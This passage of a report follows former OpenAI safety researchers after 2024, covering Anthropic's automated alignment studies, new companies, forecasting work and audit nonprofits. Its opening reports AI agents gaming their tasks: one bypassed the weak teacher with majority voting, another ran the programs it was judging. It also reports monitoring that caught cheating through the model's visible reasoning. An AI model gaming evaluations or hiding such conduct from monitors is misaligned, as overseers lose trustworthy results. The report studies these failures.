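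Some agents cheated. In math, one ignored the weak teacher and had the student choose whichever answer was most common, since that was usually correct. In coding, another ran the programs it was supposed to judge and read off the results. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries. Anthropic concluded that automated researchers will need tests they can't tamper with and people to inspect their methods and results. It also said the study didn't mean Claude was a general-purpose alignment scientist, because few alignment problems have a single score to improve.

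In their August 2026 study, Chen and colleagues moved from an experimental puzzle to ordinary safety training. Their agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to correct ten kinds of bad behavior in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards). For each behavior, five agents proposed training methods and tested them on three to five public benchmarks. The researchers kept one further benchmark hidden and rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

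The agents improved the models on all ten faults, and the gains carried over to the hidden benchmarks and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reported in its summary of the study that the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the fault.

Anthropic's summary highlights a comparison with human researchers on deception, in which the agents closed 85% of the gap and the people closed 20%. The agents' figure is from the best of about 150 attempts, while the human figure is the average for six people's proposals. When Anthropic compared the best method from each side, the agents' was 20% better. The human researchers also had at most eight hours each and couldn't revise an idea after seeing how it performed. Chen and colleagues didn't regard this as a direct comparison. They saw the result as support for a division of labor in which people choose the benchmarks,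 agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods.

Another experiment came closer to what OpenAI had planned in 2023. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align a more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet gone through most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours it found a method that needed only about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. At least by these measures, a weaker AI system aligned a stronger one. But the score covered only the ten faults that the agent was trying to fix, while Anthropic's normal training has to deal with many others, including some that have no benchmark.

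A monitoring system found cheating in 39 of about 1,600 agent runs. Anthropic was cautiously optimistic that it had caught most cases, because the model's attempts to misbehave still tended to appear in its written reasoning. It said this might not be true of future models.

All three papers used tasks on which researchers could check the answers, but the original difficulty was with tasks on which they can't. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which thanks Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo for reviewing it, is about that difficulty. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, it argues that an automated researcher can be dangerous on work that is hard to supervise, because flawed human judgment lets its errors through. Anthropic answers that better weak-to-strong methods could help train and check automated researchers on vaguer problems. That would work only if the methods carry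 over from problems with clear answers, and the mixed results on coding and the failed trial on Claude Sonnet 4 give reason to doubt that they do. OpenAI's original four-year deadline would have fallen in July 2027. By August 2026, the researchers who had moved to Anthropic had automated a useful part of alignment research, but not yet the work that people can't reliably check, which was the reason for the plan.

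### Later moves from OpenAI's safety teams

Andrea Vallone left OpenAI in January 2026 to work under Leike on Anthropic's alignment team, Field (2026) reported in *An OpenAI safety research lead departed for Anthropic*. She had spent three years at OpenAI and founded its Model Policy research team, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. In her last year at OpenAI, she led research on how a chatbot should respond to users who show signs of emotional dependence or mental distress.

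This was urgent work on a product already in use, and quite different from what Superalignment had done. Vallone's move was therefore separate from that team's breakup, but it shows that Leike's group could attract senior people from OpenAI's other safety work more than a year and a half after he left.

Several more of OpenAI's safety leaders left in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) named Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems; Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams; and Joshua Achiam, the former head of mission alignment. Axios didn't report that any of them had gone to Anthropic. Achiam planned to keep working on safe AI outside the major laboratories, according to AInauten's *OpenAI’s Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026), a summary of a Wired report. Less prominent researchers may have followed Vallone without press coverage. People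 were also leaving Anthropic by then. Huamani (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both companies, announced his resignation that September.

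## The new companies and an investment fund

Four of the 20 researchers who left went to firms founded after the departures began. Ilya Sutskever started a research company, Safe Superintelligence, and Leopold Aschenbrenner started an investment fund, Situational Awareness. John Schulman and Lilian Weng joined Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, at Thinking Machines Lab. Schulman had gone to Anthropic first.

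| | Safe Superintelligence | Thinking Machines Lab | Situational Awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launched | June 2024 | February 2025 | July 2024 |
| From the list of 20 | Sutskever | Schulman, Weng | Aschenbrenner |
| Staff | About 50 (November 2026) | About 30 (February 2025) | About 30 (November 2026) |
| Money | About $8 billion raised | $2 billion raised in 2025, more since | Over $10 billion managed |
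| Released | Nothing | A service for customizing models, research, an open model | Not a research company |

### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever announced Safe Superintelligence (SSI) on June 19, 2024, five weeks after he resigned from OpenAI. His cofounders were Daniel Levy, an OpenAI colleague, and Daniel Gross, whom Hetzner (2024) described as a former AI executive at Apple. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) calls Gross a former OpenAI researcher too, apparently by mistake.

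SSI planned to sell nothing until it had built a superintelligence. The founders called SSI "our mission, our name, and our entire product roadmap." They promised to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, and argued that a company with no product deadlines could resist short-term commercial pressure. A month earlier, Leike had complained that OpenAI was putting products ahead of safety.

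SSI had nothing to sell, so it still depended on investors, who will eventually want a return. By August 2026, some of them were pressing Sutskever to show progress toward a product, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). To keep safety ahead of capabilities, SSI would also need a way to measure both, and it has not published one.

Sutskever is the only one of the 20 known to have joined SSI. Of the six other leavers who co-wrote the Superalignment team's 2023 paper, four went to Anthropic, Aschenbrenner went into investing, and Jeffrey Wu's next employer is unconfirmed. Steven Bills and Yuri Burda's next employers are also unconfirmed. Even if all three had joined SSI, it would have taken fewer of the 20 than Anthropic did.

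SSI was also small, with ten employees in September 2024 according to CTech, an Israeli technology news site, so it can't have hired many people from any one team that summer. This evidence suggests that few, if any, of the researchers who had worked under SSI's founder followed him there.

This may be partly because Sutskever had reportedly been away from Superalignment since the board crisis, while Leike stayed until May and then recruited openly for research his former colleagues already knew. Sutskever kept SSI's research secret, so anyone thinking of following him knew much less about the work.

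Gross left SSI on June 29, 2025. Sutskever told staff and investors, in a message published by SSI (2025), that Gross's time there had been "winding down". Sutskever became chief executive and Levy president. CTech reported that Meta had tried and failed to buy SSI earlier that year, then hired Gross. His departure probably changed the research very little, since the technical staff already reported to Sutskever.

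Sutskever gave his fullest public account of the research in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that adding computing power and data no longer guaranteed progress and that AI needed new ideas. He said current models do well on difficult benchmarks but fail at some basic tasks, and that people learn far more efficiently. According to The Decoder (2025), he suggested that emotions may help people learn by acting as a "value function", a running estimate of how well things are going before the final result is known. For example, a chess player who loses a queen for nothing can tell that the move was bad before the game ends.

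Sutskever connected this to alignment. A model that learns human values from examples may apply them wrongly in an unfamiliar situation, which is a failure to generalize. Better generalization might therefore make AI both more capable and easier to align. The Superalignment team's experiments with weak supervisors were also about how a model extends what it has learned. But better generalization might not be enough for alignment, because a model could become much better at working out what people value without becoming more inclined to act on it.

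He also told Patel that he wanted to build AI that cares about sentient life, and that he had come to see more value in releasing powerful AI gradually, so that people could see what it does. This softened the original plan to go straight to superintelligence, although that remained the default. He wouldn't discuss his technical ideas.

**Money and computing power.** SSI raised $1 billion in September 2024, at a reported valuation of $5 billion. By the time Gross left, it had raised more than $3 billion and reached a valuation of $32 billion. SiliconANGLE gave the same valuation in July 2026, so that figure probably predates the deal SSI announced with the chipmaker Nvidia that month. Globes valued the deal at about $5 billion. Added to the $3 billion raised earlier, that comes to about $8 billion, the same total that FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gave in November.

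The deal will increase SSI's computing power tenfold. In their joint announcement (NVIDIA, 2026), the companies described SSI's goal as "a powerful and robustly aligned artificial intelligence" and said that Nvidia invested after getting rare access to the research. Sutskever said that SSI now had "research that is worthy of scaling up", which fits his view that a new idea has to come before large-scale computing.

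Nvidia's investment is some evidence that SSI has promising research. It is weaker evidence of progress on alignment, because Nvidia can profit from a customer with powerful models whether or not those models are safe. Globes expected SSI to spend the money on Nvidia's processors.

In August 2026 Gavin Baker, one of SSI's investors, said the company would launch its first model within days, but no model appeared. Globes reported speculation that the model could update its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, while reading a document. Existing models keep new information only until the conversation ends.

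The experts Globes cited thought such a model should also be safer. It seems at least as plausible that it would be less safe, because developers test a model with one set of weights, and a model that keeps changing its weights might soon behave differently from the version that passed the tests.

No model had appeared by November 25. FutureSearch (2026) also found no product, paper or public demonstration from SSI's first 29 months, whereas the Superalignment team published its experiments five months after it launched. SSI may have good reasons for secrecy, such as keeping a powerful technique from less careful developers, but secrecy also prevents other researchers from using its safety work or finding mistakes in it.

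### Thinking Machines Lab

Schulman joined Anthropic in August 2024 to focus on alignment. About six months later he left for Thinking Machines Lab, which Murati launched in February 2025, about five months after leaving OpenAI. He spoke warmly of Anthropic's people and research when he left, and said he had found another opportunity compelling. He became chief scientist at the new company, and Weng, the former head of OpenAI's Safety Systems team, was a cofounder.

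Most of the roughly 30 people at Thinking Machines when it launched had worked at OpenAI, but few are known to have come from its long-term safety teams. Schulman and Weng are borderline cases on the list of 20, so a stricter list might include no one from the company.

At its launch, Thinking Machines promised to prevent misuse of its models, share its methods for building safe systems, and help outside alignment researchers by publishing code, data and specifications of how its models should behave. It expected lessons from current safety work, such as red teaming and monitoring after release, to carry over to more capable systems, whereas OpenAI's Superalignment team had started out more pessimistic about existing methods.

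Murati returned to the subject in June 2026, in her first public appearance in 18 months. She argued that AI had too few structural checks, according to *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product* (Dina, 2026). Her argument was about governing AI, which is a separate problem from getting a model to pursue the right aims.

The company's first product was Tinker, a service that lets customers adapt existing models to their own needs. It has also published research and previewed a system that works with people interactively. On July 15, 2026, it released Inkling, its first model trained from scratch.

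Inkling has 975 billion parameters, but only 41 billion are active at a time, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026). This design, called a mixture of experts, makes a very large model cheaper to run by sending each piece of text through only a small part of the network, about 4% in this case. Constantin's *Thinking Machines Inkling* (2026) reported that the company admitted Inkling was not the best model available and built it for businesses to customize.

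Anyone can download Inkling's weights. This helps outside alignment researchers, who can examine the model's internal workings and retrain it, much as Kirchner and his colleagues at Anthropic did with smaller open models. People who want to remove its safeguards can also retrain it, and the company can't recall copies that others have already made. The announcement's section on safety appears among the model's capabilities, after coding and image handling.

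In January 2026, Barret Zoph, the chief technology officer and a cofounder, returned to OpenAI with Luke Metz, another cofounder, and Sam Schoenholz. None of the three is on the list of 20, so their return did not restore the safety staff OpenAI had lost.

Schulman and Weng did not go with them. Thinking Machines is their last known employer, but the evidence ends in early 2026 and either could have moved since.

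Thinking Machines raised $2 billion in July 2025, at a valuation of $12 billion. Nvidia later made what it called a "significant investment" as part of a partnership to install at least one gigawatt of Nvidia systems, about the electrical output of a large nuclear reactor. Thinking Machines was also in talks to raise at least $1 billion more at a valuation of $40 billion or higher, according to The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions*, which cited one person with knowledge of the talks.

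### Aschenbrenner's essays and fund

In June 2024, about two months after OpenAI dismissed him, Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays dedicated to Sutskever. In it, he forecast AGI by about 2027, close to the timeline OpenAI had called sensitive when explaining his dismissal.

He reached this forecast by extrapolating from two trends. The computing power used to train the best models was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold, and better algorithms were providing a similar gain. Together they multiplied effective computing power by ten each year, or by 10,000 over four years.

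Aschenbrenner argued that an increase of roughly that size had taken models from the level of a preschooler with GPT-2 to that of a bright high school student with GPT-4. He argued that another such increase could produce a model able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027. Companies could then run a great many copies of it, fit perhaps a decade of progress into a year, and reach superintelligence soon afterward. Daniel Kokotajlo and his coauthors later built their scenario *AI 2027* around a similar acceleration.

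The comparison with schoolchildren is probably the weakest step in Aschenbrenner's argument. People can measure the growth in computing power, but nothing guarantees that the next ten-thousandfold increase will improve ability as much as the last one did. Sutskever's view in 2025 that more computing power and data no longer guaranteed progress directly challenges the comparison. Aschenbrenner did allow for new methods, since better algorithms account for half of the growth in his calculation. The two disagree about whether new methods will keep arriving at a steady rate or AI needs something that nobody has found yet.

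Aschenbrenner thought alignment was unsolved but solvable, and expected AI systems to do much of the research, as in the Superalignment plan. He worried most about speed. If a decade of progress took a year, companies would have to decide whether to trust each new system before they properly understood the previous one. He also repeated his warning about weak security at AI companies, and predicted that the US government would eventually run a project to build AGI.

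Aschenbrenner, who had never managed money before, launched his fund in July 2024, according to *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* (Son, 2026). Its first backers included Daniel Gross, who had founded SSI with Sutskever the month before. The fund bought shares in companies that would gain if AI advanced as Aschenbrenner expected, including makers of memory chips and owners of data centers. By June 2026 it had gained more than 1,000% since it opened, and its assets peaked at $45 billion in early July.

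Much of this depended on borrowing. The fund reportedly used leverage of up to 400%. If that means holding $4 of shares for every $1 of investors' money, a 10% fall in share prices costs investors 40% of their money, and a 25% fall costs them all of it. Lenders demand more cash before losses reach that point, and a fund that can't provide it has to sell while the market is falling.

When chip stocks fell in July, the fund sold most or all of its publicly traded holdings to Citadel, a much larger investment firm, at a discount. Its assets dropped to about $10 billion. Some reports give its size before the crisis as more than $20 billion, not $45 billion. The larger figure may include borrowed money and the smaller one only investors' money.

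The fund soon began investing again. *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a new $400 million bet on August 6. At the end of September, the fund held more than $440 million of shares in SharonAI, an Australian company that rents out computing power for AI, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff*. Those shares fell 58% in October, though the fund may have sold before then.

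The fund's latest reported size, from November 19, 2026, is more than $10 billion, most of it in private companies. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*, citing the Financial Times, reported that an estimated $5 billion of that is a stake in Anthropic. The fund had about 30 employees, up from eight in a June filing, and was looking for a chief risk officer. Aschenbrenner was discussing borrowing again and might raise more money in 2027, but had not decided on either.

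### How far the founders still work on alignment

Sutskever has the strongest claim to be working on alignment, since he leads Safe Superintelligence (SSI), a company whose only declared goal is a safe superintelligence. His claim is also the hardest to check, because SSI has offered only general statements and the approval of an investor. Leike's team at Anthropic has published its methods and some of its failures, so other researchers can judge its progress.

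Since leaving Anthropic, Schulman has worked only partly on alignment. In 2025 he published research at Thinking Machines on adapting large models cheaply, which is as useful to commercial customers as it is for alignment experiments. That year he also worked with Anthropic researchers to study how models behave when the principles their developers have written for them conflict. This is alignment research, but it concerns existing models rather than the problem of supervising systems smarter than people. Weng's career has centered on making models safe to release. As a cofounder of a company that now sells a model, she has room to continue that work, but it isn't clear how much of her time she spends on it.

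Aschenbrenner has moved furthest from safety research. His essays discussed the alignment problem at length, but his fund's business is predicting which companies will gain from AI. He may still influence the field as a writer or as a shareholder. But his investments are likely to be worth more the faster AI grows, and he thought rapid growth would make alignment very hard to get right.

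## Forecasting, policy nonprofits and independent work

Daniel Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner expected AI to advance at about the same pace, but Kokotajlo started a nonprofit that publishes forecasts and policy proposals. Miles Brundage cofounded another nonprofit, AVERI, to promote outside audits of AI companies. Several others who left joined small research groups or worked alone.

### The AI Futures Project

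Kokotajlo was forecasting AI before he worked at OpenAI. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario in which he anticipated export controls on AI chips, training runs costing $100 million, and models that reason in writing before they answer. At OpenAI he worked on scenario planning. He and his collaborators began the first draft of his next scenario in January 2024, three months before he resigned, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

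He now runs the AI Futures Project, a seven-person research nonprofit. Its money comes mainly from one major individual donor and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker.

On April 3, 2025, the project released its best-known work, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story about a fictional company called OpenBrain whose AI agents gradually take over its research. During 2027 the agents automate all of OpenBrain's coding and speed up the next round of research, which leads to superintelligence within months. The story then splits into a "race" ending, in which misaligned AI kills humanity, and a "slowdown" ending, in which OpenBrain stops to fix the problem and people survive.

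The team wrote one period at a time, up to an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. The story drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the decisions of companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 people. Scott Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote the text to make it readable. The team wrote the race ending first, then added the other to show how things might go well from roughly the same starting point.

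*AI 2027* is so detailed that it is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. Eli Lifland, a coauthor, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team tried to choose the most likely answers to the big questions, such as timing, misalignment and government involvement. It then added details that it knew were individually unlikely, including the exact goals the AI would develop. Kokotajlo and his coauthors argued that concrete predictions let people check years later who was right.

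*AI 2027* reached far beyond AI researchers. The team counted almost a million visitors to the website in the first few weeks, and Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

AI 2027 used the year its authors thought most likely for AGI to arrive, but many readers took it as a confident prediction. The authors' medians, the dates by which they thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving, were somewhat later. A median can be years later than the most likely year. Suppose someone gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2025, 10% in 2026, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028 and 11% in 2029, with the rest spread over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the total probability doesn't pass 50% until 2029. When Kokotajlo's median was later reported to have moved later, several newspapers compared the new median with the old most likely year, which made the change look bigger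 than it was.

### The dispute over the timelines model

Alongside the story, the team published a model of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, an AI that could do an AI researcher's coding far faster and more cheaply than a person. In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published the most detailed criticism, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, which concentrates on this model rather than the story.

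One version of the model used "time horizons", a measure from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR. An AI with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds four times in five on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The forecasters started with a horizon of 15 minutes, doubling every 4.5 months. Before allowing for AI's help with research, they gave roughly 40% probability to the doubling time staying constant and a similar probability to each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before.

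The second assumption has a surprising consequence. The time needed for n doublings is

45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

Ten doublings, from 15 minutes to 256 hours, take about 29 months instead of 45, and twenty take about 40 months instead of 90. The total never reaches 45 months, however many doublings there are, so in under four years the model's AI can handle a task of any length. The starting horizon has little effect on the model's likeliest date for a superhuman coder. titotal reported that when a Reddit user changed the horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, that date was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

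titotal also objected that the forecasters had fixed the 10% figure without explaining it or allowing for uncertainty about it, even though it was one of the most influential numbers in the model. One of their arguments for accelerating growth was that companies now released models sooner after training them. titotal pointed out that this would make recent progress look faster than it was.

The team accepted that last point, paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, and apologized for a graph that didn't represent the model's typical results, but it disagreed with most of the critique. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* estimates that the main correction would have pushed the median for a superhuman coder back by about nine months. Lifland defended accelerating growth by arguing that going from one-day to ten-day projects is harder for an AI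 than going from 100-year to 1,000-year projects, which would require few new skills. He conceded that the exact curve was fairly arbitrary, but said that even without accelerating growth there would be more than a 10% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027.

Lifland's argument supports some acceleration, but it is strongest for very long tasks, whereas the model applied the speedup from the first 15 minutes in many of its runs. titotal's criticism therefore considerably weakens the model as independent evidence for 2027. It weakens the scenario less, because the date didn't originally come from the model. One author later recalled that they had first set AGI in 2027 based on a personal median and a crude version of the later reasoning. The forecast was always largely a judgment by people who had followed the field closely, and the equations made it look precise.

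### How the forecasts moved

Kokotajlo's published median forecasts moved later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. The project counts an AI as AGI when it is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It considers coding fully automated when a leading company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

| When he made the forecast | Median for AGI | Median for full coding automation |
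|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 2027 | — |
| April 2025 | 2028 | — |
| November 2025 | About 2030 | — |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | — | November 2027 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the April revision to faster progress on METR's coding tasks and Kokotajlo's surprise at how good Claude Opus 4.6 was. By August the team was extrapolating not only time horizons but also AI companies' revenue and "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. The three methods gave similar dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), but Lifland's median for full coding automation was January 2030, more than two years after Kokotajlo's.

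The team also graded its scenario against events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) reports that, by the end of 2025, measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted speed. For example, the best score on a standard test of fixing software bugs was 74.5% in mid-2025, compared with a prediction of 85%. OpenAI's revenue, however, was slightly above the forecast. The August update put the overall pace at 70% to 90%. The team was grading its own work, but it published each prediction and result for others to check.

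Their largest revision came on November 10, 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was therefore multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7, a level the *AI 2027* scenario had placed five months later. They all now thought that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. They put the chance of AI able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. They also called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

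Even in Kokotajlo's version of the team's model, the most aggressive one, so large a speedup by November had less than a 4% chance. To produce new dates, the team kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. Those futures are a small minority that the forecasters had considered very unlikely three months earlier, so the precise month deserves little weight. The simpler extrapolations mostly pointed to dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. They don't have this problem, but they depend on a recent trend continuing.

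Some critics thought the team had overreacted. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepted much of METR's analysis but argued that it concerned only the automation of AI research. An automated researcher might not soon lead to AI that beats experts at everything, because AI might still need data from fields where data is slow to collect, and METR's estimate is no evidence either way.

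*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used internal figures from OpenAI and Google on the length of research tasks their AI could complete. At an 80% success rate, the original *AI 2027* curve implied that AI could complete tasks more than 110 times longer than either company found. This discrepancy is a serious problem for the time-horizon method, since real work is messier than a benchmark. The November forecast rested mainly on the overall speed of research at Anthropic, so the discrepancy is weaker evidence against it. AI that can't finish long projects alone might still help people do them much faster.

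Kokotajlo gave a slightly more cautious forecast than the November headline when he discussed it later that month with Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he said full automation of AI research was "slightly more likely than not" in 2027. Erdil put the chance of a rapid, self-reinforcing acceleration in the next three years at 10% to 20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. They agreed that even the lower estimate was high enough to need a serious plan.

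*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a world in which the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It came out in July as a recommendation, whereas *AI 2027* was only a forecast. Its proposals include slower research, more openness from AI companies, and spreading power among more companies and countries. Kokotajlo now campaigns against the kind of race he used to predict, which gives critics a reason to check his forecasts for bias, though it is some reassurance that he has moved his dates both earlier and later.

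### Brundage and AVERI

By the time he resigned, Brundage had decided to work on AI policy from a nonprofit, where he could publish freely and speak about the whole industry. He cofounded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in 2025 and launched it publicly on January 15, 2026. In *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026), he said he had learned at OpenAI that AI companies "write their own rules", because nobody forces them to let outsiders check whether a system is safe.

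AVERI promotes what Brundage calls "frontier AI auditing" (*The Launch of AVERI*). Independent auditors would get secure access to a developer's private information, verify its safety and security claims, and assess its systems and practices against a common standard. This goes further than red teaming, which covers only the model's behavior. In *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed AVERI's case for auditing the organization instead of the individual model. A test of a finished model can't establish whether its developer protects it from theft or how staff used it before its release.

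Brundage and more than 30 coauthors published a detailed proposal on the day of the launch. It defines four "AI Assurance Levels". Level 1 is close to the limited outside testing that companies already arrange, and Level 4 would give governments enough confidence to rely on the results in an international treaty. Without such levels, a company could advertise a shallow audit as if it were a deep one.

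No American federal law required such audits when AVERI launched, so Brundage hoped other pressures would create demand. Business customers might insist on an audit, insurers might require one for coverage, and investors might want one before a company goes public. But auditors paid by the companies they examine have a reason to be lenient. Brundage has warned against large numbers of "low-grade audits" and suggested a body like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects financial auditors in the United States and was created in response to the Enron scandal.

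Another obstacle is finding auditors. They need technical skill and knowledge of governance, and AI companies can pay such people very well. Brundage proposed mixed teams that might include an accountant, a cybersecurity tester, someone from a safety nonprofit and an academic.

AVERI planned some pilot audits but does not want to become a large auditing firm. By its launch it had raised $7.5 million toward a goal of $13 million, which would pay for 14 staff for two years. The $7.5 million would support the same number of staff for about 14 months. The donors include Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, and the AI Underwriting Company, which insures against AI risks and could benefit if audits became common. Some current and former employees of AI companies, none of them executives, have also given money. No donor provides a majority of the funding.

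Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered AVERI free use of their models. The offers are useful for research and worth much less than a salary from one of these companies, but AVERI will have to show that they don't make it more lenient toward the firms whose audits it wants to shape.

AVERI's early output is mostly research and standards. Besides the proposal, its staff helped write AEF-1, the first standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators. Brundage considers it a "bronze standard" and wants something stricter. His colleague Sean McGregor released BenchRisk, a method for judging whether a benchmark is reliable. An auditor could use it on a company's private tests and report on their quality without revealing the questions.

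Brundage was still AVERI's executive director in autumn 2026, when he and Patricia Paskov were mentoring researchers through MATS, an AI safety training program, according to MATS's *Patricia Paskov & Miles Brundage (AVERI)*. IFP's *Miles Brundage* lists him as an adviser to the research group Epoch AI and the RAND Corporation. He can now publish what he likes, but he no longer has the access he had as an adviser to OpenAI's executives. Auditing is partly an attempt to gain that kind of access for outsiders in general.

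### Smaller groups and independent researchers

Cullen O'Keefe became director of research at the Institute for Law & AI, a nonprofit. He has worked on "law-following AI", the idea that developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal orders, even from their owners. A human employee told to commit fraud can refuse, and may go to prison for obeying. The threat of prison doesn't deter an AI agent, so an owner could use obedient agents to do things that human staff would resist. The idea adds a limit to alignment, because an agent perfectly aligned with a criminal would help with the crime.

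Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AGI readiness at OpenAI, moved to Eleos AI Research, which studies AI welfare. Its research covers whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally, and what people would owe them if so.

Steven Adler writes independently about AI safety and the conduct of AI companies, mainly in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*. As an independent researcher, Richard Ngo has worked on theories of how intelligent agents form from smaller parts with their own aims. He also writes fiction about AI.

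Ryan Lowe helped lead OpenAI's early work on training language models with human feedback. He later worked with the Meaning Alignment Institute, a nonprofit, on aligning AI systems and the institutions around them with what people value. He is not on the list of 20, and the date he left OpenAI is unconfirmed.

Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher under Brundage, also left in 2024, which raises the minimum count to 21. She wrote on X in May that she had given notice on the 14th, a few hours before she heard that Sutskever and Leike were leaving, and that she had decided independently.

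The current employers of Krueger, William Saunders, Girish Sastry and Carroll Wainwright are unconfirmed. Saunders testified to the Senate in September 2024, and all four signed the court request in April 2025.

### Acting together

These people did not share an employer, but some of them signed several of the same documents. The table counts only named signers who had worked at OpenAI.

| Document | Date | Former OpenAI signers | Known 2024 leavers among them |
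|---|---|---|---|
| "A Right to Warn about Advanced AI" | June 2024 | 5 | Kokotajlo, Saunders |
| Letter on SB 1047 | August 2024 | 2 | Kokotajlo, Saunders |
| Court brief in Musk's lawsuit | April 2025 | 12 | Adler, Campbell, Kokotajlo, Krueger, Markov, Ngo, Saunders, Wu |
| Letter to two attorneys general | April 2025 | 9 | Adler, Kokotajlo, Krueger |

The first came less than three weeks after the public learned of OpenAI's lifelong non-disparagement agreements. Thirteen people signed it. Six were anonymous, including four who still worked at OpenAI. The other named signers were Jacob Hilton, Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, all formerly of OpenAI, and two people from Google DeepMind. The signers asked AI companies to stop punishing criticism about risk, set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards, regulators and independent experts, and allow staff to go public if those channels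 failed. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report a crime, but much of what worried the signers was legal.

In August 2024, Kokotajlo and Saunders wrote to California's leaders about SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans and would have protected whistleblowers. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that the federal government should make such rules. Kokotajlo and Saunders replied that they had resigned because they lost trust in the company, and that the public needed a law for the same reason. In September, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a separate letter supporting the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

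The court brief had the widest support among the people who left in 2024. At least eight of its twelve signers left that year, and the departure dates of some others are unconfirmed. The twelve argued that OpenAI would betray the mission that had attracted them if its nonprofit gave up control. In his declaration, Todor Markov called the company's charter a "smoke screen" that attracted idealistic staff but did nothing to restrain OpenAI.

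OpenAI replied that its nonprofit "isn't going anywhere", Goldman reported. It said it would turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. It added that Anthropic, where Markov and some of the other former employees worked, had the same structure. The comparison of structures is fair, but the brief was about OpenAI's promise to its staff and donors that a nonprofit would control it, and Anthropic had never made that promise.

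Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers declined to accept the brief. She was deciding which of Musk's claims could go forward, and wrote that the former employees' factual assertions didn't help her with the legal questions at that stage. She did not rule on whether their account was true. The timing may have counted against them, since she had accepted a brief from the advocacy group Encode earlier in the case, when she was deciding whether to block OpenAI's restructuring immediately.

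Twelve days after filing it, five of the twelve signed an open letter with Lowe, three other former OpenAI researchers and more than 20 outside experts. They asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the restructuring (Goldman, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*). The attorneys general were a better choice of audience because OpenAI needed approval from both. OpenAI again mentioned Anthropic, and the organizers answered that none of the former OpenAI employees who signed worked there.

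In May 2025 OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would keep control after all, following talks with both attorneys general. Other groups had pressed for the same thing and Musk was suing, so the former employees don't deserve sole credit. But unlike most other critics, they could describe from experience what OpenAI had promised the people it hired.

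## Government posts

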